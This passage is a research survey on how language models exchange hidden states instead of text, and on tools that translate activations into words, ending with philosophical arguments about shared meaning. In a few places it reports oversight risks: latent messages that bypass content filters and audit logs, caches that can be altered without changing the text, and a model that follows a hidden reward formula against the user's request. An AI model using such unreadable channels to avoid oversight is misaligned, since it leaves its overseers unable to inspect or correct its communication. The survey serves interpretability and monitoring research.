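In one task, the first agent knew which of ten entries it needed and the second had the table of entries, so the first had to send a request and the second had to reply. Accuracy was 9.8% without messages, 100% with the correct messages and 0% with messages from another example. When the agents exchanged messages just once, at the end, accuracy was only 10.8%, because the second agent didn't learn in time which entry to look up.

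They also split the evidence for science questions between two agents:

| Messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.6% |
| Right messages, four exchanges | 80.8% |
| Messages from another question, four exchanges | 46.8% |
| Right messages, one exchange just before the answer | 87.8% |

One exchange worked better here because each agent could interpret its own evidence first. The swaps leave little doubt that the receiver used the messages' content, but that content could have been very simple. Each question had eight possible answers, so three bits could identify the correct one. The researchers had trained the messages to preserve the answer label, and a message meaning only "the answer is C" would have met that aim. A single word could do the same, and Gazzaev and colleagues leave the comparison with text for future work.

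The researchers also found no detectable benefit when they reused the channels on other tasks without further training. The adapters therefore seem to have learned a separate code for each task, and the experiments give no evidence of a general language of hidden states.

### Moving a state between different models

*See What I See, Know What I Think* points out that most research on sharing caches uses copies of one model. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) extended the same idea from geometric similarity to changes in output. The study used four older models with up to 7 billion parameters: Qwen2, Phi-3-mini, Mistral and FLAN-T5.

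For one pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, Cárdenas Piepereit compared the trained models with untrained copies that had random weights. The scores for the middle layers show how misleading a similarity measure can be:

| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| mKNN | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Training seems to have removed almost all the similarity when it is measured with CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models, which dominate CKA and Procrustes but affect mKNN less. CKA's high chance baseline for small samples may also contribute, since the comparison used only a few dozen words. Only mKNN gave the expected result, but one pair of models is too few to establish a general pattern.

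Cárdenas Piepereit next trained a small network to translate hidden states for questions from one model to another. For three pairs of models, the translated state's nearest match among 20 test questions was the correct one 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance.

To test whether the translated vectors could influence the receiver, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted them during text generation. The receiver's prompt contained only "Answer:". After a middle layer, the translated vector replaced the hidden state of the last prompt token, and the model then wrote up to 25 tokens. A trial counted as a success if the embedding of this text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. A control used the vector for an unrelated question.

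| Sender and receiver | Correct vector | Wrong vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |

Both pairs with Mistral as the receiver had passed the retrieval test, but neither showed any effect here. The one positive result was 7 successes in 30 trials, which is only just statistically significant. The 30 trials were three attempts at each of ten questions, so they provide less evidence than 30 different questions would.

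Even the successful outputs were only loosely related to the questions. After receiving the vector for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. A question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit describes this as transferring a vehicle (a pattern that affects the receiver) without its content.

The failures with Mistral don't prove that such transfer is impossible, because the study replaced only one hidden state at one layer and used compressed versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral. Interlat did better between different model families, with a 71.4% success rate on unseen Alfworld tasks when a Qwen model sent messages to a LLaMA model, but its receiver had been trained to use those messages. These results suggest that a map between two spaces is often not enough, and that the receiver may also need training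 to use the vectors.

### A language model between specialists

In *AI Mindmeld*, Golkar, Kovalic and Ho (2026) used LLMs to connect models that have no language. They chose three specialist models for proteins and three for small molecules. The LLMs were two versions of Gemma 3 and the much larger Kimi K2.6. They left all these models unchanged and trained a separate connector from each specialist to each LLM.

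A prompt might read "Tell me about the protein", followed by an empty slot. The specialist turns the protein's amino-acid sequence into a vector, and the connector uses it to change the LLM's hidden state at the slot. At each of six layers, a linear map plus a constant turns the specialist's vector into a vector δ. The connector mixes the direction of δ with that of the existing hidden state h:

u = (1 − α) h/|h| + α δ/|δ|

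The new hidden state has the direction of u and the original length of h. The value of α is learned during training and controls how strongly the specialist's vector affects the result.

Golkar and colleagues first fitted the maps so that δ resembled the hidden states the LLM produces for an object's name after processing a description of the object. They then trained the connectors on questions about proteins or molecules. The specialists' vectors therefore enter a space that the LLM has organised through language, even though the specialists never use words.

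With Kimi K2.6, the protein connectors scored 0.92 to 0.93 on familiar types of yes-or-no question about new proteins. The score is the probability that the LLM ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The connectors also worked on some new types of question. Kimi scored 0.89 to 0.93 when judging whether a molecule weighed more than a certain amount, but was near chance at recognising whether a molecule was a metabolite, a substance involved in an organism's metabolism.

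In a harder test, the LLM had to judge whether a protein catalysed a reaction involving a given molecule, although the researchers had trained the two connectors separately and never on such questions. Kimi ranked a true pair above a mismatched one 57% of the time for new molecules, compared with 50% for guessing. With larger specialists and more elaborate connectors, this rose to 75%. The smallest LLM did little better than chance. Giving the LLM vectors from three protein models at once also helped Kimi but made the smallest model worse.

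Of these systems, *AI Mindmeld* comes closest to using an LLM as a shared space for communication. The protein and molecule models can't use each other's vectors, but the LLM can relate both to what it has learned from text. Performance improves with larger LLMs, which suggests that this knowledge matters as well as the connectors.

The LLMs still had trouble interpreting the vectors. They sometimes mistook a protein's vector for a familiar word or the name of another substance. For example, one LLM took a toxin for something called "Biotin-16-XX". All three LLMs also did worse on protein questions when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Golkar and colleagues suggest training future LLMs to accept such vectors as normal inputs. The scores show that the LLM can extract information from the vectors, but they don't show whether it would do better or worse if given the specialists'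 predictions as text.

### Messages that people can't read

A person can read a text message between agents and notice a mistake or a harmful instruction. People cannot check hidden states and caches as directly, because these consist of vectors, which, unlike word indices, have no dictionary entries to look up.

Researchers can recover some information from these messages with additional tools. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that simple classifiers could identify the task and each agent's role almost perfectly from the hidden states in a four-agent system. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a channel between models that process both images and text, and found a small set of widely reused features. Knowing a message's topic or active features is still much less than knowing what it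 causes the receiver to do.

Cárdenas Piepereit warns that an operator who switches to latent messages to save time may also put them out of reach of content filters and audit logs. People can inspect text, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Liu recommends sending a short readable message with the latent one where oversight matters. Developers would have to link the two securely, because someone could alter the cache without changing the text. Even an unaltered cache could contain information that the text omits, so developers would also need to test whether the receiver acts on that information.

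## Words as the common code between models and people

When models exchange vectors, either their vector spaces have to match or someone has to train a converter between them. A simpler option is to share only the vocabulary. Models trained on English text can all process the word "red", even if each represents it with a different vector. A sender could therefore transmit the word, and the receiver would use its own vector for it.

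### Sending numbers that stand for words

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system called SYNC on this idea in *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector*. The sender and the receiver share a numbered list of 221 English words. The sender reads a description that the receiver can't see, such as "A is red and sweet", and chooses up to four words from the list for each object. It then sends the numbers of those words, grouped by object, with a weight for each word.

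The receiver needs a direction for every word on the list. To get the one for "red", the researchers run the receiver on two texts that differ in one place, where one has "red" and the other has the neutral filler "unknown". They subtract the second hidden state at that place from the first, and average the difference over twelve generic contexts:

d(w) = (1/12) Σₜ [h(t, w) − h(t, unknown)]

Here h(t, w) is the receiver's hidden state for the word w in context t, at a chosen layer. This takes no training and no data from the other model.

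The receiver's prompt contains four slots for each object, all filled with "unknown". When a message arrives, the software adds the direction for "red" to the hidden state in one of object A's slots and the direction for "sweet" to the hidden state in another. The receiver then continues its computation and answers questions that the sender was not given.

To test whether the receiver uses each fact separately, Li and colleagues made two versions of every test scene. In the first version of one scene, for example, candy A is red and sweet and candy B is green and sour. The second version swaps the colours and keeps the tastes. The receiver answers one question about colour and one about taste for each version, and a scene counts as a success only if all four answers are correct. A receiver without a message scores zero, because it gives the same colour answer both times.

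The researchers chose the layer and the strength of the change on four receivers, then kept both fixed for nine newer receivers and three new senders. Across the 25 pairs of different models, success on 572 new scenes ranged from 72.0% to 98.3%. When they pointed each word to another word's direction, without altering the message or the size of the change, success was at most 4.4%. The receivers were evidently using the particular words and not just reacting to a disturbance. The table shows six of the receivers, with messages from a Gemma 4 model:

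| Receiver | Directions added at an early layer | Same words as text | Directions added at middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 81.2% | 86.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.3% | 98.6% | 77.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 92.0% | 94.2% | 14.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 76.0% | 87.8% | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.3% | 97.7% | 4.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 96.9% | 96.7% | 0.7% |

SYNC had no consistent advantage over text. The two largest receivers did equally well with both, while some smaller ones did up to 14.1 points better with text, and SYNC took 19 to 28% longer. The accuracy gap was much wider in a task about landmarks, where the sender might read "QUVO is at Meteora" and the receiver had to identify which object was in Greece. SYNC succeeded on 24 to 64% of these scenes, compared with 87 to 97% for text.

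SYNC did better than most text formats when the strength of a word mattered. In one test, each object had two competing values, such as two colours, and the receiver had to tell which was stronger. SYNC can express this by adding one direction at full strength and the other at half. On two receivers, this scored 36 and 34 points higher than printing the weights as numbers, though on one of them, words such as "probably" worked better still.

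The method is also closer to text than it first appears. The sender generates its words as text, and performance was poor when the words were instead taken from the sender's hidden states. For the receiver, the researchers tried adding the embedding of "red" minus the embedding of "unknown" at the input, which amounts to putting "red" in the slot. This worked at least as well as the fitted directions on the four receivers used for development.

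SYNC therefore shows that a common vocabulary is enough to convey simple facts between models. It doesn't show that their vectors are arranged differently, since the method would work just as well whether or not "red" and "green" were neighbours in both spaces. It also succeeds only with facts that a short list of words can express.

### Why middle layers failed

Adding the directions at middle layers failed on seven of the nine newer receivers because a transformer uses keys and values at each layer to retrieve information from earlier text. If the software adds "red" halfway through the network, the keys and values in the lower half still represent "unknown", so the fact isn't available in those layers when the model processes the question.

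Li and colleagues tested this by adding the facts early and then restoring the neutral keys and values in the lower half of the network. On two receivers, success fell from 88.5% and 100% to at most 2.1%, and on a third it fell from 100% to 59.4%. At late layers, even the receiver's own hidden states for the correct facts didn't work.

The usable layers differ between models, but a simple test can identify them. The researchers added one word to each of two objects and asked the receiver which object had which word. From the results, they correctly predicted whether SYNC would work in all 45 combinations of receiver and depth they tested.

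This makes weak results from injecting states at middle layers harder to interpret. In Cárdenas Piepereit's study, translated vectors had no detectable effect on Mistral, although many had passed a retrieval test. In SYNC, a newer and larger Mistral model went from 0.7% to 96.9% when the researchers moved the change from middle layers to an early one. The earlier failure may therefore have been due to the choice of layer rather than the translation.

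However, the layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, which directly determines the next word, so the first word of the answer didn't depend on looking back at the replaced state. Dumas and colleagues changed a model's output by copying hidden states at that position in middle layers, though within a single model. The translated vectors were also imprecise: the right match ranked first only about half the time. Inserting the receiver's own hidden state for the question in the same place would help separate the two explanations.

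### Reading words from hidden states

People can read words but not vectors, so a vocabulary could also connect models with people. The logit lens already turns a middle layer's hidden state into a list of words. It works poorly in earlier layers because the coordinates change from layer to layer.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They measure how a small change in a hidden state at one layer affects the final hidden states at the same position and later ones. They average this effect over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

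J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J is a matrix that converts a hidden state h from that layer into its typical contribution to the final layer. The model's usual output step then turns Jh into a score for every token. Because J is an average, the scores reflect which tokens the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to produce, rather than its effect in one particular sentence.

Each token has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden state. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the vectors were (2, 0) for "spider" and (0, 2) for "ant". A hidden state of (3, 1) would then score 6 for "spider" and 2 for "ant". Swapping the two concepts would change the hidden state to (1, 3), which reverses the scores.

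Gurnee and colleagues used such swaps to test whether the words describe something the model is using. They gave Claude models prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the J-lens listed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken step like this, the answer changed as predicted 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

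Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out how many legs it has. This is evidence against the animal swap changing the answer directly, which could happen if the vector for "spider" already contained some information about "eight". A single swap could also redirect different computations. After the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 similar trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength.

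The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states that can be built from a few J-lens vectors. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. For 90 prompts, the researchers found a direction for the unspoken concept without using the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from altering the J-space in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

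Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on these words. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A list of J-lens words can be accurate and still omit most of the processing. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* cautions that the J-space is only meant to approximate the space in which the model works.

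The standard J-lens also covers only single-token concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to longer phrases by ranking candidates. To check that the ranking reflects the hidden state, the researchers swap in a different state and keep the candidates the same.

Directions of this kind exist in many models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports tests on 19 language models from five families. In 18 of them, adding a model's own vector for a word made that word the most probable of 1,500 candidates for at least 92% of the words tested. The study also concludes that language and vision models approximately agree in this space, up to a rotation. Models can thus have a common vocabulary and similar geometry, though SYNC needs only the vocabulary.

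### Models that describe hidden states

A list of words doesn't explain how the concepts relate to one another. Researchers have therefore trained LLMs to take hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences, a task known as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks. "Activation" here means a hidden state.

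An activation oracle receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" At each question mark that serves as a placeholder, the software adds a hidden state v from the model under study to the oracle's own hidden state h:

h′ = h + |h| v / |v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can accept vectors from different layers. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a hidden state.

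An oracle could answer many such questions without revealing anything new about the model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the hidden state and then answer from that text. In that case, a correct answer would show only that the hidden state contains the text.

One test by Karvonen and colleagues reduces this problem. They used 20 versions of a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The word was absent from the prompts, so reconstructing the text wouldn't reveal it. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In a test with encoded secret instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. The oracle can evidently recover some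 information that the text doesn't state, but it still missed most of the secret words.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. A verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a short description z, and a reconstructor tries to recover the hidden state from the description alone. The training minimises the average of

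|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers first teach both models with summaries of text written by Claude, because training is otherwise unstable. Their finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the hidden states of three Claude models.

The researchers tested some descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of this line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

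This edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is better evidence because the edited description didn't contain the new answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. After the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

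Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to a new instruction. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a "belief" about rewards.

### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

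Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a description can identify a hidden state without being true of it. The nickname "Tiny" can pick out the tallest person in an office if everyone knows who it refers to. Similarly, the reconstructor only needs enough information to find the right vector.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first recovered 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims about the text were implausible.

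The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, recovered 67% of the variance. The ordinary autoencoder was also unreliable, and the share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. This was a small model with little training data, and the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. The text supported about 64% of that autoencoder's claims about theme, but only 24% of its claims about specific details.

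Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder can separate a true description from a false one. The test used the reconstructor to compare each description with the actual hidden state. The correct description matched better than descriptions of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which, with 35 cases, is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

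Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's own description as the true one, though it may already have contained errors. The result still fits how these models learn, because nothing in the training rewards a description for ruling out a similar but false one. Rewriting the descriptions in different words made little difference, which makes a private code between the two models a less likely explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found only small losses when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French.

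In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training that directly rewarded the verbalizer for true claims. Another LLM checked the claims against the text. The verbalizer's descriptions became substantially more accurate, but when the researchers used this reward throughout training, it learned to make vague claims.

Their evaluations also tested for information that a model has but can't easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its hidden states than with the text itself. These answers can be checked against facts about the writers and books, which makes them better evidence than reconstruction scores. But the verbalizer may still have recovered part of the text and inferred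 the answers from that. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use.

Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the technique behind a mathematical answer rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Another test was to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor the improved methods raised its score. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. Someone checking a model's motives cares most about such questions of cause, which can't be answered by comparing a description with the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

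### Coining words for machine concepts

All these methods describe a model's states in words that people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such words won't always be enough, because models have some concepts that people lack. One example is the idea behind a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised expert players. Using a familiar word for an unfamiliar concept can also mislead. If researchers call a pattern in a model "sentiment", they may overlook how it differs from what people mean by the word.

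Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words instead. They add one entry to a model's vocabulary and train only that entry's embedding, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contain the new word. Because nothing else in the model changes, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. Users can combine the new word with ordinary language, for example by putting "very" or "not" before it.

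Two of their experiments used new words to teach human concepts to a Gemma model. One word made the model much more likely to meet a minimum length, which the original model never did on the test questions. The other greatly increased the variety of its answers when it was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9. The original model mostly chose 5 or 7, and after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen target. Uniform random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses.

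In a third experiment, which went in the other direction, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the highest and lowest scoring ones, to capture what Gemma rates as good. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for an "extremely good" response, with the new word in place of "good", and 3.2 when it asked for an "extremely not good" one. When the task was a tiramisu recipe, Gemma answered the first request effusively and refused the second. A person can learn something about Gemma's preferences from this, but the difference is modest and the concept is hardly alien.

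One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that short words are easier to reuse and combine, as "house" is in "houseboat". Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen, because a system that surpasses people will rely on ideas humans don't yet have. Their best evidence that people can learn such ideas is earlier work in which researchers extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

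Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked whether a model can explain a new word. They trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B and asked the model for synonyms and longer descriptions, which a Gemini model condensed into one instruction. To check an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is that of the training examples:

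| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked, even though the researchers had never trained the model to describe the words. But the researchers had chosen all seven concepts themselves, so the results don't show that people can learn a new concept this way. Another experiment came closer to showing this. It used a new word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time with examples in the prompt. A user could use the word to ask for such answers without being able to say what they have in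 common.

The synonyms were less informative. For the frequent use of "like", the model gave "solitary", "lone" and "single". The researchers had started that embedding from the word "single", so these synonyms probably reflect its starting point more than the concept.

One synonym for the new word that meant single-sentence answers was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which didn't have the new word in its vocabulary, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning that it works as a request for brevity with models but not with people. That is their own judgement of how people would understand it, and some readers might guess that a "lack answer" leaves things out.

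## Whether shared structure amounts to shared meaning

Two systems can have similar geometry, or even exchange vectors successfully, without it being clear that they mean the same things. The simplest argument that they do has two premises:

1. The relations among a system's representations fix what each of them means.
2. Two systems have representations with the same relations.

If both premises are true, matching representations in the two systems have the same meaning. The first premise is philosophical, but researchers can test the second by measurement.

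### Comparing minds with different dimensions

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a version of the first premise long before LLMs existed. In his state-space semantics, a concept is a position in the space of a neural network's possible states, and concepts close together have similar meanings. A face-recognition network, for example, might have a space in which one dimension is nose width and faces that people find alike are near each other.

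Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the dimensions of the spaces mean the same, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. Their 1999 paper *All at Sea in Semantic Space* illustrates the problem with two people who have much the same concept of Nebraska, except that one thinks of it as about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, and the theory has no rule for comparing positions across the two. People's beliefs nearly always differ somewhere, so on this theory hardly any two people could be said to share a concept.

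Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't have to match as long as the distances do. To show this, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compare to species with different senses. Three encodings recorded how much light each sample reflected at various wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits or in a more spread-out form. The fourth, the sequential encoding, gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour.

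For each network, they calculated the distance between every pair of samples in the hidden layer, which lies between the input and the output. They then correlated these distances across networks, which is essentially RSA without the ranking step.

| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different random starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Different light-based encodings | Above 0.8 |
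| Same encoding, between 3 and 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal and sequential encodings, in a second experiment | About 0.3 |

The third row is the most direct evidence against the objection about dimensions, because a network with three hidden units and one with ten have spaces with different numbers of dimensions. The hidden layers weren't just copying the input, since distances in those layers correlated only weakly with distances between the input patterns.

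The evidence about different senses is weaker. Two of the light-based encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, so agreement between those networks is not surprising. The decimal and sequential encodings had almost nothing in common, which makes them the best test of the claim about species, and they gave the weakest match. Laakso and Cottrell think the most likely reason was the shorter training in the second experiment. A 2000 version of the study compared the order of the distances instead. Shea reports in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003) that it found high similarity between all networks with at least three hidden units.

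All the networks had also learned the same five colour labels, which alone would tend to push samples of one colour together and samples of different colours apart. But learning the same labels doesn't guarantee that networks will arrange the samples in the same way. Shea cites other networks that learned a common task but arranged the items quite differently.

### Vehicle and content

Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded, because the dimensions that Laakso and Cottrell did without were neural ones, each being the activity of one unit. The Nebraska problem concerns semantic dimensions, which are the properties a person uses to think about something. A method could match brain states across brains of different sizes without matching what those states mean.

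Shea's answer depends on the distinction between a representation's vehicle, which is the physical or computational thing that carries it, and its content, which is what it represents. The English word "dog" and the French word "chien" are different vehicles with the same content. The written word "gift" is one vehicle with two contents, because it means "present" in English and "poison" in German.

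Shea argues that the vehicles in these networks are clusters of hidden states, not individual units. Adding a unit therefore need not add a semantic dimension, and networks of different sizes can have the same clusters. Distances between states help to identify the clusters but don't determine their content. A cluster's content comes, roughly, from the property that its samples share and that matters for the network's task. For example, a cluster represents red because red samples produce it and the network uses it to label them red.

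This answers the objection about dimensions well, but it gives up the first premise. Shea treats a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as strong evidence of shared content only when the networks have learned to give the same outputs for the same samples, so the content depends largely on the training situation. A low score also does not prove that the content differs, because two networks could have clusters for the same five colours but arrange them differently.

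By 1998 Churchland, too, had stopped relying on structure alone. In a passage Shea quotes, Churchland says that a point's content depends on both its position relative to other points and its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Fodor and Lepore think such causal relations make the geometry unnecessary. If a dimension represents redness because red things cause activity along it, a mental representation could just as well represent dogs because dogs cause it, wherever it lies in the space.

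### Why structure alone doesn't fix reference

Reference is the relation between a word and the things it picks out, such as between "dog" and dogs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even a complete list of true sentences can't determine what the words in them refer to.

Suppose the world contains only a dog called Rex, a cat called Tom and a teapot, and that Rex barks and chases Tom. Now reinterpret every word by putting the teapot in place of the dog, the dog in place of the cat, and the cat in place of the teapot. "Rex" then refers to the teapot and "Tom" to the dog, "barks" applies to the teapot, and "chases" holds between the teapot and the dog. "Rex barks" and "Rex chases Tom" are still true, but the first is now about the teapot, and the second is about the teapot and the dog.

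The same method works for any number of objects and sentences. If π is the rule that swaps the objects, then for every name a and every predicate F,

a is in F exactly when π(a) is in π(F)

where π(F) is the set of things that have replaced the members of F. Every sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and every logical relation between sentences stays the same. The structure of the language does not distinguish the normal interpretation from the scrambled one.

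Even if two embedding spaces are irregular enough that only one match between them fits, that match connects vectors to other vectors, not to dogs or teapots. This problem is separate from that of interchangeable items, which can prevent researchers from matching the spaces.

One reply to Putnam is that the scrambled interpretation is illegitimate because "the things that have replaced barking things" is not a natural category. Another is that dogs, not teapots, cause people to use the word "dog". Putnam answered that "cause" is itself a word and can be reinterpreted in the same way. Critics respond that causation itself connects the word to dogs, whatever anyone's theory of causation refers to. If they are right, reference can be definite, but something in addition to structure has to make it so.

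A second thought experiment applies this to LLMs. A developer swaps "hot" and "cold" throughout a large collection of English text, then trains one model on the original and another on the altered version. Both models have the same settings and the same random starting numbers, except that the starting vectors of the two words are also swapped. The second model will be a copy of the first with the two labels swapped, so matching the two spaces by their shape will pair "hot" in the first with "cold" in the second.

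That pairing correctly matches words that play the same role. But an English speaker who asks the second model about a stove that has been on for an hour will read that it is cold. In a community where people used "cold" for high temperatures, the same answer would be true. The model's internal structure is the same in both cases, so whether its words mean what readers take them to mean depends partly on how those readers use the words.

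The developer could also swap "summer" with "winter", "oven" with "freezer", and so on. If the language of heat and cold were perfectly symmetrical, the altered text would have the same statistics as the original, and no model could learn from it which words were for high temperatures. English isn't symmetrical, since "cold" is also the name of an illness but "hot" isn't. Such irregularities help to determine each word's role among other words, but they connect the word to a temperature only if some of those other words are already connected to the world.

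### How much structure models share

The second premise is that two systems have the same relations, but so far researchers have found only similar ones. Language models arrange image captions in very similar ways, while the arrangements in vision and language models match mainly in their broad neighbourhoods. Even if relations did fix meaning, the argument would show at most that the two systems have similar meanings.

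Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a sentence that is true of one state can be false of the other. A landscape with a hungry tiger may look much like one without, but an animal's survival can depend on telling them apart. Things are also similar only in particular respects, and a single similarity score doesn't show which.

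Shea accepts that similar content makes sense only if identical content is at least possible, but doesn't think identical content has to be as common. A theory can still explain a good deal with similar content even if identical content is rare in practice. How much similarity is enough seems to depend on the use. A search engine may still be helpful if it returns a report about a coma when someone asks about a death, but a medical records system that confuses the two is not helpful.

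Closeness in an embedding space often reflects topic more than meaning. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, such as weather, food and baths, so methods like word2vec tend to put them near each other. A translation between two models' embeddings can therefore map "hot" to the right region and still match it with "cold".

Cárdenas Piepereit compared shared topic with shared meaning in four LLMs, using 12 pairs of words or phrases on related topics and 12 pairs of synonyms. In Qwen2 and Mistral, the related pairs were significantly closer than other pairs at all five layers tested. The synonyms were reliably closer at every layer only in Mistral. In the middle layers of the other three models, they were not significantly closer than chance. At one layer of Phi-3, their average similarity was 0.69, below the baseline of 0.81. With only 12 pairs of each kind, the test could easily miss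 a real effect, and the models were small or old, so larger ones may well do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that neighbours in a space are alike in meaning.

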